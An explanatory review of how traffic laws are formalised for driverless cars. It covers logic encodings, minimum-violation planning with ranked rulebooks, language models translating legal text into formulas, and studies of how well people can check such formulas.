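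The team found many more distance violations than Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff had in 2016, and they attribute the difference to the reaction time, which the earlier study had set to zero. The two studies also used different recordings, so the difference may have other causes. But if the reaction time does explain it, whether a driver counted as breaking the law depended on a number that is not in the law.

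About 90% of vehicles at the junctions satisfied the stop-sign formula, but most vehicles in the recordings never passed a stop sign. Those vehicles still count as satisfying it, because an "if … then" formula is true whenever its "if" part is false. If one vehicle in five had faced a stop sign, for example, half of those would have broken the rule. Some drivers rolled through slowly, and others stopped on the line or just past it. Maierhofer and colleagues also report that 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, but those were simulated cars behaving at random.

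A high violation rate can mean either that drivers break the law or that the formula is stricter than the law. Esterle and colleagues used their recordings partly to find mistakes in their definitions, and suggest that a rate close to 100% would probably indicate an error in the formula. This is a sensible check for gross mistakes, but it doesn't help much at 37%. Adjusting a formula until most drivers pass would treat common habits, such as rolling stops, as the legal standard.

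The tests also omit many situations that cause trouble on real roads. The junction formulas do not cover pedestrians, cyclists, buses, trams, signals from police officers or anything that blocks the view. Esterle and colleagues left out breakdowns, indicators, lane markings and poor visibility, and postponed the rules on right of way and choice of lane. The motorway team had a formula for making room for vehicles joining from a ramp, but its recordings contained no ramps. None of these sets of formulas covers the woman waiting at the kerb or the van broken down beside a solid line.

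### Rules that an exception can defeat

Putting exceptions into the premise becomes awkward when there are many, because each new one means rewriting the rule. Defeasible logic keeps them separate. A defeasible rule holds unless an exception or a stronger rule overrides it, and a ranking records which rule is stronger. Deontic logic adds labels for what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted. Hanif Bhuiyan and colleagues combine the two logics for the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, in a paper in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022).

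Rule 140 forbids a driver to overtake unless the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. In simplified notation, it becomes two rules and a ranking:

- r1: ⇒ forbidden to overtake
- r2: clear view and can overtake safely ⇒ permitted to overtake
- r2 > r1

The first rule has no conditions, so overtaking is forbidden by default. If the system can establish both conditions in the second rule, the permission overrides the prohibition. If it cannot tell whether the view is clear, the prohibition still applies. Without the ranking, the two rules would contradict each other and neither conclusion would follow. Some statements, such as "a motorbike is a vehicle", are strict and nothing can override them.

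This handles exceptions well, but not vague words. The formula treats "can overtake safely" as a single statement that is true or false, and the logic doesn't define it, so a separate program has to calculate a threshold. Bhuiyan and colleagues tested such a program on forty overtaking manoeuvres in eight traffic scenarios, and asked ordinary drivers and experts to judge the same manoeuvres. People agreed with the program's verdict 84% of the time on average in clear cases, but only 59% in borderline cases, which the team had placed close to the program's thresholds.

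Bhuiyan and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that the borderline cases really were borderline. That seems right, but it also means the experiment gives little support to the exact thresholds, since slightly different ones might have done just as well. The researchers also had no authoritative answers to compare with, because in Australia only the courts can give a binding interpretation.

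A published encoding of Rule 141 in formal logic contains a mistake. The rule forbids overtaking on the left, with several exceptions. One exception lets a driver pass a stationary vehicle if it "can be safely overtaken to the left". The formula allows this only if the driver can pass safely in a marked lane, a condition that the law attaches to a different exception. On a road without lane markings, a car using this formula would wait behind a parked lorry that the law allows it to pass. The formula is consistent and a computer can run it, so only someone who compares it with the legal text would find the error.

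### When lawyers and engineers work together

The same volume reports a larger project, in which Lukas Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center worked with a carmaker, a law firm and a software company. They identified more than 160 German rules that matter for motorway driving and formalised 111 of them. Most of the others only define terms.

The 111 formulas needed more than 600 terms. The team assumed that a car's sensors could recognise about half of these directly, such as "vehicle" or "in front of", and built the rest from other terms. There were fewer than 60 terms that the team could not define completely, about half of them because they are vague legal concepts. But many rules depend on those terms, so the team could formalise only 62% of the 111 rules completely.

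The word "generally" in the German rule on distance was difficult to formalise because it leaves room for exceptions, such as driving in a convoy or moving off after waiting in traffic. Nobody can list every exception, so Westhofen and colleagues wrote two formulas, one that detects when a driver has certainly complied and another that detects when a driver has certainly broken the rule. In their example, the violation formula applies only above 10 metres per second and outside convoys. A car that follows closely at 8 metres per second while a queue starts to move satisfies neither formula, so they don't determine whether the driver complied.

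This translation is more faithful than a single threshold because it keeps the doubtful cases visible. It works well for judging a drive afterwards, when a lawyer can examine those cases, but a planner can't leave them undecided. It could keep to behaviour that certainly complies, but it would then follow a stricter rule than the law requires.

Westhofen and colleagues were mainly concerned that lawyers and engineers can use the same word for different things. "Distance" could refer to space or to time, until a legal analysis settles on space. "Vehicle" is riskier because it seems to need no discussion. In their hypothetical example, an engineer trains a perception system only on pictures of wheeled road vehicles, while the lawyer's definition also covers vehicles on rails. The car might then leave too little room beside a train.

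In such an incident, the system would have worked as its engineers intended, although its failure to recognise the train as a vehicle would look like a perception failure. Better cameras would not help. The remedy is to record who defined each term and how, so that somebody can trace the mistake to the definition. Westhofen and colleagues found that without such records it is almost impossible to keep track of so many rules.

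### What the formulas can settle

Formal rules make it possible to check far more driving than lawyers could review. They can also reveal contradictions that readers overlook. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) examines a European rule that requires professional drivers to take an uninterrupted break of 45 minutes after four and a half hours at the wheel. The next sentence of the rule allows two shorter breaks instead, provided that they comply with the first paragraph. Read strictly, two shorter breaks can never comply, because the first paragraph requires an uninterrupted break. People understand what the legislators meant, but a literal program would reject the shorter breaks. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes to search for conflicts systematically by running formal versions of several traffic rules side by side.

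Maierhofer and colleagues argue that traffic rules are vague because courts have to decide cases with little evidence, and that the law can now be exact because autonomous vehicles record the traffic around them. This argument works for facts such as the distance between two cars. It is weaker where legislators used a vague word to allow for judgment in individual cases, as Westhofen and colleagues think they did with "generally". Even a perfect recording of a car following closely in a slow queue does not show whether the driver deserves an exception.

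Formal logic also does not determine a rule's parameters, since the same formula works equally well with 0.3 seconds or 1 second. But once a team has written the value down, a regulator can object to it, test it or replace it, which nobody can do with a number hidden in a planner's code.

A car may be unable to satisfy two formalized rules at once, even if they are consistent in ordinary traffic. For example, it may have to cross a solid line to keep a safe distance from a cyclist. A checker can detect that no available path satisfies both rules, but it cannot determine which one the car should break unless the rules are ranked.

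## What should a vehicle do when it cannot keep every rule?

A planner that treats every rule as absolute discards each path that breaks one, and sometimes no path remains. Suppose a delivery van has stopped in a driverless car's lane, beside a solid centre line, in a country whose traffic code forbids crossing the line even to pass a stationary vehicle. Going round the van breaks that rule, and staying behind it for long enough breaks the duty not to obstruct traffic. The planning software reports that the problem has no solution, but the car must still either wait or go round.

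*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) describes one remedy, a series of fallbacks. An ordinary planner looks for a path that satisfies every rule, and a repair program may try to fix a path that falls short. If both fail, another program looks for the path that breaks the rules least. Since following that path means deliberately breaking rules, a remote safety operator or an automated checker should approve it first. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. For a car already standing behind the van, this presumably means staying there.

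*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) goes further and treats no planning problem as impossible. Its method, developed at the self-driving car company nuTonomy, scores every path by how badly it breaks each rule. The car then takes the best path available, even if every path breaks the rules badly.

### Measuring a violation

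Minimum-violation planning means choosing the path that breaks the rules least. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) presents a three-step version for cars that find the right-hand lane blocked.

1. Keep only the paths that reach the destination.
2. Among those, keep the paths with the lowest level of violation.
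3. Among those, take the fastest.

One way to measure a violation is by how much of the trip would have to be deleted for the rest to comply. If a car spends six seconds over a solid line on an otherwise lawful trip, deleting those six seconds leaves a lawful trip, so the score is six multiplied by a weight for the rule's importance.

The way a rule measures violations affects how the car drives. Censi and colleagues consider a speed rule that scores 0 if the car stays below the limit throughout and 1 otherwise. Under this rule, a car that has to exceed the limit scores no better for exceeding it only briefly. They suggest counting the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess.

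Halder and colleagues found a similar problem with scoring lane departures. If the score is the greatest distance by which a car leaves its lane, a car that returns after passing an obstacle scores the same as one that never returns. When they measured only time outside the lane, the car in a simulated junction drove off the road and did not return. Their own measure combines distance and time.

### Three ways to choose

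One path may score better on one rule and worse on another, so the scores alone don't determine which path is best. The delivery van example shows how much the choice of path depends on the way the scores are compared.

The car is standing behind the van. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it can get round the van and back into its lane in six seconds, covering 36 metres. An oncoming car will reach the same spot in eight seconds, so crossing now leaves a gap of two seconds. Suppose the manufacturer requires a gap of three seconds. The car could also let the oncoming car pass and set off after ten seconds, or wait for the van's driver to return, which takes five minutes. None of these options causes a collision, so the rule against collisions is not enough to choose between them.

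| Option | Shortfall in the safety gap | Time over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross now | 1 s | 6 s | 0 s |
| Cross later | 0 s | 6 s | 10 s |
| Wait | 0 s | 0 s | 300 s |

**Weighted sum.** The designer gives each rule a weight, multiplies each violation by its weight and adds up the results:

total = w₁ × gap shortfall + w₂ × time over line + w₃ × delay

The car takes the option with the lowest total. With weights of 8, 5 and 1, crossing now totals 8 + 30 + 0 = 38, crossing later totals 0 + 30 + 10 = 40, and waiting totals 300, so the car crosses now.

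Under **strict priority**, the designer ranks the rules from top to bottom. The planner compares two options on the highest rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter. Suppose the safety gap comes first, then the line, then delay. Crossing now has the worst safety gap, so the planner rejects it. The other two options tie on the gap, but only waiting keeps the car off the line, so the car waits for five minutes.

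Censi and colleagues define a rulebook as a set of rules with an order of priority that may be incomplete. One rule can rank above another, the two can have equal rank, or the designer can leave them unranked. Path A is at least as good as path B if, for every rule that A breaks more badly than B does, A breaks a higher-ranked rule less badly.

Suppose keeping a safe gap ranks above both staying out of the other lane and avoiding delay, but nobody has ranked those two against each other. Crossing the line later and waiting are then both better than crossing now, because their safer gaps matter more than their longer delays. Waiting causes more delay than crossing later but avoids crossing the line, and no higher rule separates them. The rulebook therefore rules out crossing now but does not choose between the other two.

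The result depends on the facts as well as the method. If the van's driver came back after 20 seconds, the weighted sum would give waiting a penalty of only 20, and the car would wait. Strict priority would still make it wait, and the rulebook would still permit either waiting or crossing later.

### Many small gains against one large harm

In the weighted sum, saving ten seconds was enough to justify pulling out too close to an oncoming car. The margin was only two points, and raising the weight on the safety gap from 8 to 12 would have made the car cross later. But a larger weight only increases the delay needed to produce the same choice. With a weight of 100, crossing now has a penalty of 130, and crossing later has a penalty of 30 plus the delay in seconds. If traffic would keep the car waiting for more than 100 seconds, it still pulls out into a gap that the manufacturer considers too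 short.

Engineers can respond by making the weights very unequal. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) sort nine kinds of rule into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency) and give the higher tiers much larger weights. They acknowledge that a large enough gain in a lower tier can still outweigh a violation in a higher one.

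Hajieghrary and colleagues' planner also squares each violation, so small ones receive very small penalties. Suppose the top tier has a weight of 10,000 and the next tier 100. A violation of 0.05 in the top tier adds a penalty of 25, while a violation of 0.6 in the next tier adds 36, so the planner accepts the top-tier violation to avoid the lower-tier one. They chose squares because they made the calculation more reliable.

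In return, the method is fast. The planner runs ten times a second, and in simulations of 150 recorded traffic scenarios it took a median of 28 milliseconds and at most 104 to find a path. On average it kept sixteen safety and traffic rules about as well as the recorded human drivers had, but compliance fell by 2.3 percentage points for the speed limit and by 2.9 and 2.1 for two rules about staying on suitable road surfaces. The planner also records how far it relaxed each rule in every cycle, so engineers can check this afterwards.

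Another, more basic argument for weights is that people trade rules against one another. Most would accept driving over a solid line for six seconds on an empty road to avoid blocking a street for an hour. A weighted sum can express that judgement directly.

### Trivial differences at the top

Strict priority has the opposite problem. Halder and colleagues give the example of two paths with violations of (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2), where the first number belongs to the higher rule. Strict priority selects the first path because its violation of the higher rule is 0.001 smaller, even though it breaks the lower rule fifty times as badly.

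If not crossing the line ranks above avoiding delay, the car behind the van would wait five hours just as it would wait five minutes. Swapping the two rules doesn't help much, because the car would then cross the line to save a single second.

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) avoids some of this by giving each rule a threshold below which violations count as zero. Suppose the rule against delay ranks above the rule against crossing the line, but only delay beyond 60 seconds counts. If the van will leave in 20 seconds, waiting for it breaks no rule, so the car waits. If the van will stay for five minutes, waiting for it violates the delay rule by 240 seconds. Crossing once the oncoming car has passed doesn't violate that rule, so the car crosses then. This is close to what a sensible driver does, although the planner has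 to predict when the van will leave.

Halder and colleagues instead group violations into intervals and treat those in the same interval as equal. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h might then count the same as exceeding it by 1 km/h, while 10 km/h over would count as much worse.

Both remedies still have a cutoff at which a small difference determines what the car does. With the 60-second threshold, a delay of 59 seconds has no effect, but a delay of 61 seconds outweighs any amount of time over the line. The traffic code does not specify the 60 seconds, so the designer has to choose it. Still, a threshold is easier to defend to a regulator than a weight, because it has a plain meaning: the car may hold up traffic for a minute before crossing the line becomes an option.

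### Strict priority in one number

Planners have usually handled strict priority by solving one optimisation problem per rule. They find the smallest possible violation of the top rule, hold that fixed, then do the same for the next rule, and so on. This is slow, and each step leaves fewer paths to choose from.

Halder and colleagues found a way to solve a single problem instead. Their planner checks rules written in signal temporal logic and turns each violation into a whole-number level. It then packs all the levels into one number, much as the hundreds, tens and units of an ordinary number each have their own place. In an example with a broken-down vehicle, the rules are to avoid collisions, make progress and stay in lane, in that order:

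total = 32 × collision level + 4 × progress level + lane level

The progress level cannot exceed 6 and the lane level cannot exceed 3, so together they add at most 27. A collision adds 32, so it always outweighs them. Passing the vehicle and returning to the lane has levels of (0, 1, 1) and a total of 5. Staying in the lane but making little progress has levels of (0, 5, 0) and a total of 20, so the car passes.

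This formula is a weighted sum, but it reproduces strict priority exactly for the rounded levels. Because the levels have a maximum, small gains on lower rules cannot add up to more than one step on a higher rule, so the usual objection to weights does not apply.

The team gave the planner twelve ranked rules and tested it on 1,750 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public benchmark for motion planning. In one, an ambulance comes up behind the car at a busy junction. The car leaves its lane to let the ambulance through, returns, and then brakes hard when an impatient driver cuts in front.

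| Method | Average computing time | Scenarios with no plan found |
|---|---|---|
| One problem per rule | 4.9 s | 51.3% |
| All rules in one number | 0.38 s | Not affected by this kind of failure |

When the slower method found a plan, its results were nearly identical to those of the single-number method. It failed in the other cases because it must hold every earlier score fixed, which the single-number method does not require.

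Even 0.38 seconds is a long time for a moving car, which travels more than five metres in that time at 50 km/h. It is almost twice the planner's time step of 0.2 seconds. Halder and colleagues ran their tests on a workstation processor and have not yet tried the method on a real car.

The planner's three-second horizon is a harder limitation in the delivery van case. The weighted planner of Hajieghrary and colleagues has the same horizon. Over those three seconds, waiting and crossing later are the same plan, because the vehicle stands still in both. A planner with this horizon cannot compare a five-minute wait behind the van with a ten-second one, so another part of the system has to decide how long to wait.

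### When nobody has ranked the rules

A rulebook with unranked rules can leave the choice to the designer, as it did with waiting and crossing later. Censi and colleagues intend this, following the maxim that "good specifications specify little". They want a shared rulebook to fix only what matters and leave the rest to each manufacturer.

In one blocked-lane example, one path squeezes past an obstacle without leaving the lane, and another crosses the lane boundary to keep more clearance. The rules for staying in the lane and keeping clear of obstacles are unranked, so neither path is better. A designer can then add the missing priority. In planning tests for nuTonomy's research car, the car crossed the boundary when clearance ranked first and squeezed past when staying in the lane ranked first.

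This freedom is reasonable when the remaining options differ only in style. It is less reasonable for the delivery van, which must either break a traffic law or block a street for five minutes. A rulebook at least shows that the choice is still open, whereas a weighted sum always produces an answer, even if nobody thought about the weights.

Designers can also merge rules of equal rank into a single score, for example with a weighted sum. Manas and colleagues describe a related scheme in which every rule belongs to a class and the classes are fully ranked, so any two rules either have equal rank or one outranks the other.

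Even a complete ranking of the rules may not determine what the vehicle should do if the designer has not decided how to treat risk. Wongpiromsarn imagines a car travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on the pavement, 25 metres ahead. Avoiding a collision ranks first and staying in lane second. If the car keeps its speed, there is a 0.1% chance of a collision. Braking gently raises the chance to 1%, because some pedestrians take the slowing as an invitation to cross, though any impact would be at a lower speed. Braking hard or moving a metre sideways would eliminate the risk of a collision.

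If the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of collision, the car carries on as before. If the designer accepts only a smaller chance, the car brakes hard, or moves sideways if being a metre outside the lane is tolerable. If the designer considers only the worst possible impact, and tolerates one at the lower speed, the car brakes gently. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no path is best under every reasonable measure of risk. The same applies to the van, since the oncoming car might speed up.

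### Who sets the order

A small change to the ranking of rules can change which vehicle a car hits. Censi and colleagues tested a case in which two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and the car cannot stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path allowed more braking and a slower impact. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault ranked above avoiding others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was travelling the wrong way. The second ranking protects the company from liability but makes the impact faster.

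Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate. Their production software used about 15 rules, but they estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups. They considered the order of the groups open to discussion, except that human safety should come first.

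Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, collected 19 driving rules and note that there are more than 10³⁵ possible priority orders. They reduce the problem by ranking groups of rules. Their own order agreed with about 81% of crowd judgements, but they describe it only as a baseline. An ambulance on duty may need to put progress above keeping to the correct side of the road, and a car with weak brakes should give more priority to keeping its distance.

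Published rankings of the rules differ even for ordinary driving. Hajieghrary and colleagues put keeping a distance from other vehicles in the lowest tier, below passenger comfort, though avoiding collisions has its own rule at the top. Halder and colleagues rank progress above staying in lane in their example with the broken-down vehicle. But in their list of twelve rules, staying in lane comes sixth and keeping to schedule last, so a car following it would presumably wait.

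Traffic codes settle some of these questions, for example by ranking a police officer's signals above traffic lights. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) describes the British Highway Code's hierarchy of road users, which gives more responsibility to those who can do greater harm, so a driver has more than a cyclist. But this hierarchy ranks people rather than rules, so it doesn't settle whether a vehicle should cross a solid line to avoid blocking a street.

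An exception to a rule sets priorities for a particular situation. Britain's exception for stationary vehicles lets a driver cross the line to pass a stationary van if the road is clear, but it does not specify how many seconds away an oncoming car must be for the road to count as clear.

Regulators could specify more of the order of priority among rules without designing the whole planner. Wongpiromsarn suggests a regulator could publish a rulebook for judging drives after they happen, and manufacturers could add their own risk measures for planning. An inspector with such a rulebook might have caught the wrong ranking behind Waymo's school bus recall.

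## Can language models translate the rules, and can people check the result?

A regulator that wanted to publish a rulebook would first need the rules as formulas, and writing formulas by hand is slow. Even the large project by Westhofen and colleagues covered only motorway driving in one country. Rules differ between places. Only some allow a right turn at a red light, for example, and Arizona's driving handbook tells drivers to slow down immediately in a severe dust storm. Legislators also amend the rules, and somebody has to update every affected formula by the time the change takes effect. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, argue that hand-written rule bases take too much labour to build and maintain at this scale.

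Simple automated translation produces many rules that people must correct. Ortiz, Gilpin and Cardenas (2023), in *Semi-Automated Synthesis of Driving Rules*, searched fifteen American and Australian driving handbooks for words such as "if" and split each matching sentence into a condition and an action. Only 67 of the resulting rules were usable without correction, and the team corrected about 205 more by hand. One handbook tells drivers to continue through an intersection if they are already in it when they see an emergency vehicle. The program left the emergency vehicle out of the condition, which produced a rule to continue through any intersection the car is in.

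### From a sentence to a formula

Language models can handle much more varied sentences than a keyword search can. Researchers typically divide the work into steps:

1. Split the rule into conditions, duties and exceptions.
2. Match each part to a term that the car's software can evaluate, such as "in front of" or "at a crossroads".
3. Combine the terms into a formula.
4. Run the formula through a parser, a program that rejects anything ungrammatical.
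5. Ask a person to compare the formula with the law.

Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024), in *TR2MTL*, tested an early version of this method on 50 rules from the German traffic code and the Vienna Convention. They gave each model a template of permitted operators, a list of terms and two worked examples with intermediate steps. They ran every rule five times and kept the most common answer. OpenAI's GPT-4 translated 72.91% of the rules correctly, compared with 43.75% when the examples showed only the finished formulas. These figures equal 35 and 21 rules out of 48, presumably because two of the 50 served as the examples.

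A translation counted as correct if it meant the same as the researchers' own formula. The most common errors involved logical connectives. One rule begins "At roundabouts and crossroads", but a formula that uses "and" here applies only when a car is at both at once. Of the five models, only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 used "or". All of GPT-4's formulas were grammatical, so the parser could not catch the mistakes in them.

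### What counts as a correct translation

Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, checked translations by human judgement instead of against a reference formula. They took twenty rules about solid white lines from German court decisions and had GPT-4.1 translate them into the logic programming language Prolog. Their prompt instructs the model to identify who must do what and under which conditions, and then to describe the scene, including facts that the rule leaves unstated, such as that a solid centre line separates traffic travelling in opposite directions. The model then writes the program and explains it.

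Experts accepted 15 of the 20 programs produced with the new prompt. They accepted 12 when the model worked from nineteen examples instead, and 11 when it also received the rules in simplified English. The new prompt's advantage over the nineteen examples alone is small, since the verdicts differed on only five rules, four of them in favour of the new prompt. None of the methods captured the reasoning in a rule that a driver should not start to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line.

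A program counted as correct in this test if it ran and kept the rule's meaning, but a car might still be unable to use it. One rule allows overtaking beside a solid line if the driver keeps "a sufficient distance" from others, and another allows crossing the line "only in exceptional cases". The experts accepted the new prompt's translations of both rules. The model often turned vague phrases into terms such as safe_distance without giving a number, which is faithful to the law but means an engineer still has to choose the distance.

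A car also has to know which rules apply to its situation, so Jian and colleagues labelled 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law with the features of the scenes they cover, such as a work zone or a T-junction. A provision applies when the scene has all of its features. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, then lists what the car must and must not do. Across 896 combinations of features, its lists scored 0.73 out of 1 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions. The model scored 0.23 and 0.15 when it relied only on its own knowledge of the law.

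These scores measure how many words the lists share with requirements the researchers derived by hand. Shared words are weak evidence of shared meaning. "Keep 50 metres from the vehicle ahead" and "keep 100 metres from the vehicle ahead" have six of their seven words in common, so one would score 0.86 against the other. Jian and colleagues also used a measure that gives credit for paraphrases, on which the lists scored 0.59 and 0.70.

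In a field trial, Jian and colleagues installed a monitor based on their method in 20 autonomous vehicles at a national competition, where the cars drove on real roads among simulated traffic. The monitor detected illegal manoeuvres across lane markings by 85% of the cars, and experts confirmed its results. But a rule against crossing a double yellow line is already clear, so the trial shows little about how well the method handles vague wording.

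Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, also judge formulas by the driving they produce. Their language model drafts specifications for dangerous test situations, such as a car cutting in too closely, and a checker reports errors for the model to fix. Other software then generates trajectories that satisfy the specification. For 11 of 16 types of crash situation, at least one trajectory passed an independent check. Researchers could test translated traffic rules similarly, by generating driving that satisfies a formula and judging whether that driving is acceptable.

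### Short instructions and long laws

Comparing a translation with a single reference formula works poorly when the sentence has two reasonable readings. For example, the instruction "go first to the depot, then to the dock and stay there" does not settle whether a robot may pass through the dock on its way to the depot. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) found in *NEUROSTAR* that two standard test sets consistently treat the lenient reading as correct, so a system can score well by learning that convention. When they removed ambiguous sentences and reworded a few others, their own system's accuracy rose from 87.8% to 96.4% on one set and from 75.8% to 100% on the other. Language models can therefore translate short, unambiguous instructions almost perfectly.

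Traffic law is much harder to translate. Saha and colleagues generated formulas for 108 sections of Virginia's driving code. These sections average 273 words, while the robot instructions in one of the standard sets average nine. They used two language models, each at two levels of randomness, to produce four formulas per text. All four had the same meaning for 87% of the robot instructions but only 25% of the Virginia sections. Some of the disagreement must come from plain mistakes, since long sections with cross-references are easy to misread.

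### Pulling over for an ambulance

One section of the Virginia code applies when an emergency vehicle approaches with its lights and siren on. Other drivers must move to the nearest edge of the road "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit", clear of any intersection. They must stop there until the vehicle has passed, unless a police officer directs otherwise. The formula from Saha and colleagues' system can be simplified to:

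always ( emergency vehicle approaching and no officer directing traffic → eventually ( car is stopped at the side, until the vehicle is no longer approaching or an officer directs traffic ) )

Saha and colleagues present the formula as an example of their system's strengths. It includes the exception for police officers and specifies how long the car must stay, and the full version also keeps the car out of intersections. But it replaces "as quickly as conditions permit" with "eventually", which means at any time before the recording ends. A car could hold up an ambulance for five minutes, finish its trip and park at the kerb. It would still satisfy the formula, because it would then be stopped at the side with no emergency vehicle approaching.

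A time limit would rule this out, but the law does not contain one. A ten-second limit is too long on an empty road and may be too short in dense traffic. If the translator adds a number anyway, readers cannot tell from the formula alone that it did not come from the law.

People make the same kind of change when they prepare rules for a model. Manas and colleagues considered the German duty to keep a vehicle under control too ambiguous, so before testing the models they replaced it with a duty to drive below the speed limit. The new version no longer requires drivers to slow down in fog. The accuracy scores could not reflect this loss, because the models were never given the original wording.

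A translation can also be too vague. Virginia's law against aggressive driving lists offences such as speeding, following too closely and ignoring lane markings. Saha and colleagues' system reduced the list to "always (not driving aggressively)", because its vocabulary of 352 terms included one for aggressive driving. The system also often dropped distances and speeds, because the vocabulary had no terms for them.

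Most of these experiments used models that were small or already old by late 2026, and stronger models would presumably make fewer mistakes with "and" and "or". A stronger model might also generate a sensible time limit for pulling over. But somebody would still have to decide whether to accept that limit, and they could do that only if the output indicated that the law doesn't specify one.

### Who settles a disagreement

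Disagreement between translations is a useful warning that a rule may be ambiguous. Saha and colleagues' system searches for short sequences of events that satisfy one formula but violate another. A language model then judges whether each sequence fits the law, and the generators revise their formulas. Within eight rounds, this process produced a final formula for 107 of the 108 sections. But a lawyer who saw only the final formulas would not know that the first drafts had disagreed on three quarters of the sections.

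The researchers then checked the results themselves. For each formula, at least two of them examined one of the shortest sequences that violated it and decided whether the sequence also broke the law. It did for 89 of 106 formulas. This test can show that a formula is too strict, but not that it is too lenient. The car that parks after blocking an ambulance satisfies its formula, so nobody would have examined that sequence.

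*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) proposes asking a person instead. The program keeps a list of all the formulas that fit the person's answers so far, finds a sequence that one formula allows and another forbids, and asks whether that sequence is acceptable. In the paper's example, a user wants a robot to deliver each object before picking up another. The program shows the user a sequence in which the robot picks up two objects and then makes a delivery. When the user rejects it, the program discards every formula that allows it. The program can also ask in plain language whether something is missing.

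Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 target formulas, with up to 5.1 million candidates to choose from. It found the right formula every time when it compared all the candidates, and needed fewer than seven questions on average after ten initial examples. However, the answers came from a simulated teacher that always had access to the target formula.

For the ambulance rule, the program might show a car that drives past clear kerb for 20 seconds before it stops. Most people could judge that example more easily than a formula. But two lawyers might disagree about a car that stops after eight seconds, and the law does not determine which of them is right. Whoever decides sets the rule for every car that uses the formula. With Westhofen and colleagues' separate formulas for certain compliance and certain violation, nobody would have to decide, but the eight-second car would remain unclassified.

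### Can people see what a formula permits?

*Specification Engineering*, the report of a software researchers' seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, notes that language models do not guarantee correct specifications, so people will need new ways to validate the specifications. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers that claimed people could interpret temporal logic, and found that none had tested this on anyone but its authors. Many researchers assume that formulas are easy to check because every symbol has a definite meaning, unlike the parameters of a neural network.

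In one test, 62 adults, including some specialists in formal methods, saw a capture-the-flag game on a grid. The blue team had to bring a flag home without being caught by red players, who never moved. A formula limited how blue could move, and participants had to decide whether every path that satisfied it would win. If some paths lost, the formula was under-specified.

Suppose a formula requires blue to avoid the red players for the first 20 steps and to bring the flag home within 30. This formula permits blue to walk into a red player at step 25, even though the formula looks safe.

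Each participant judged 30 cases, and on average they got 45% right. Half of the specifications in the full set were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid formulas and usually wrong about formulas that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that some people stopped looking once they had found one winning path. For a driverless car, wrongly answering "valid" is the more dangerous error, because the checker approves a rule that permits a crash.

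Unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main problem. Participants preferred an indented English version to the raw formula or a decision tree, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. Participants more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the 13 who knew the subject well were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether showing their work helps people judge formulas. Most of the 55 participants were in one of three groups, each of which judged ten formulas. One group only gave verdicts. The other two had to draw three winning paths before answering "valid", or one losing path before answering "invalid". In one of these two groups, software also checked that each path satisfied the formula.

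| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing paths took almost twice as long and did not significantly improve accuracy. The scores were higher than in the first study, but participants chose between two answers instead of three, so guessing alone would give 50%. Without feedback, about a third of the paths people drew did not satisfy the formula.

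Drawing three winning paths is also the wrong way to find a losing one. One participant had a better strategy, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If the robot couldn't get caught, the participant only had to check that it would reach the goal in time.

Both studies used an abstract game, and many participants had never seen temporal logic. An engineer with more time and proper tools would probably do better. Training might also help, though a single session leaves little time to learn. *Tempus fugit* (2026) describes a computer game that teaches people to read basic temporal logic, but its developers do not consider it a substitute for a course. But participants in the two studies knew exactly what counted as winning, whereas someone checking the ambulance formula also has to decide what "as quickly as conditions permit" means.

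### Checking with examples

Supporters of formal methods can reply that people should check a formula with software that shows what it permits, not just by reading it. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* describes STL Debugger, a tool that generates an example satisfying the user's formula. The user can compare the example with what they meant and revise the formula. The developers found this useful even with backgrounds in logic, but that is their own experience, not a controlled test.

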